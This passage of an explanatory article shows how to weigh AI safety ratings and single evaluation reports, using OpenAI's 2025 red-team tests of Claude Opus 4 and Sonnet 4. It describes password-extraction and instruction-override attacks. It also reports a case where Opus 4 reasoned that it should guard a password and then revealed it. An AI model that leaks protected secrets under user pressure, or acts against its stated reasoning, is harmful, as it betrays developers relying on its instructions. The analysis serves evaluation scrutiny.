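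The overall grade includes some criteria that have little to do with whether a company's models are safe. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. For readers interested in external testing, the evidence for the three criteria is more useful than the overall grade.

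A rating of a company's promises can differ from a rating of its practice. The index praises OpenAI's outside testing, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company's framework only 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI had promised only that it would work with outsiders when it judged deeper testing necessary and when this was feasible. Both ratings can be fair because OpenAI did more than it had promised. A customer choosing a model today would care more about what OpenAI did, while a regulator would worry that the company could stop the extra testing.

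### Checking a single report

The questions below can help a reader decide how much to rely on a single evaluation report. The answers use OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example.

| Question | What the report settles | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What does it claim? | It explores how the models might misbehave in difficult situations | How often they misbehave in ordinary use |
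| Who tested, and what could they gain? | A competitor, openly | Whether OpenAI chose tests that suited its own models |
| Which version and settings? | The public models through the developer interface, usually with reasoning on and with some outer safeguards relaxed | How the consumer apps behaved |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | They made few adjustments for Claude | Whether people who knew Claude better would have found worse failures |
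| Do the tasks match the claim? | Examples show what the models faced, such as attempts to extract a hidden password | Whether guarding a password predicts how a model guards customers' data |
| Is the scoring right? | OpenAI found grader errors that affected one comparison | Whether similar errors remain elsewhere |
| Could chance explain the result? | Both Claude models and o3 scored 100% on the password test, so it can't rank them | How often each would leak a password over millions of attempts |
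| Can others check it? | Anyone could use the models at the time, and one group of tests builds on published research | The exact results, without OpenAI's internal tools and full set of prompts |
| Is it still current? | Newer Claude models have replaced both | Whether the newer models share the same weaknesses |

The question about effort matters most for one of Claude's best results. OpenAI tested whether models would follow a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, and both Claude models slightly outperformed o3. But people had found the prompts by attacking particular models, mainly OpenAI's own, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. Prompts that work on one model may fail on another that is no more resistant to attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like.

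Unlike scores alone, the published examples also show that a model's reasoning is not proof that it will behave safely. In one, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it and that it should protect the password, then revealed the password anyway.

A company choosing between these models in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Claude followed a developer's instructions well under the attacks OpenAI tried, but not that it was the safer model overall. A third team could have tested whether Claude's lead was real by spending as long attacking Claude as OpenAI's testers had spent attacking their own models, then running both sets of prompts on all six models.
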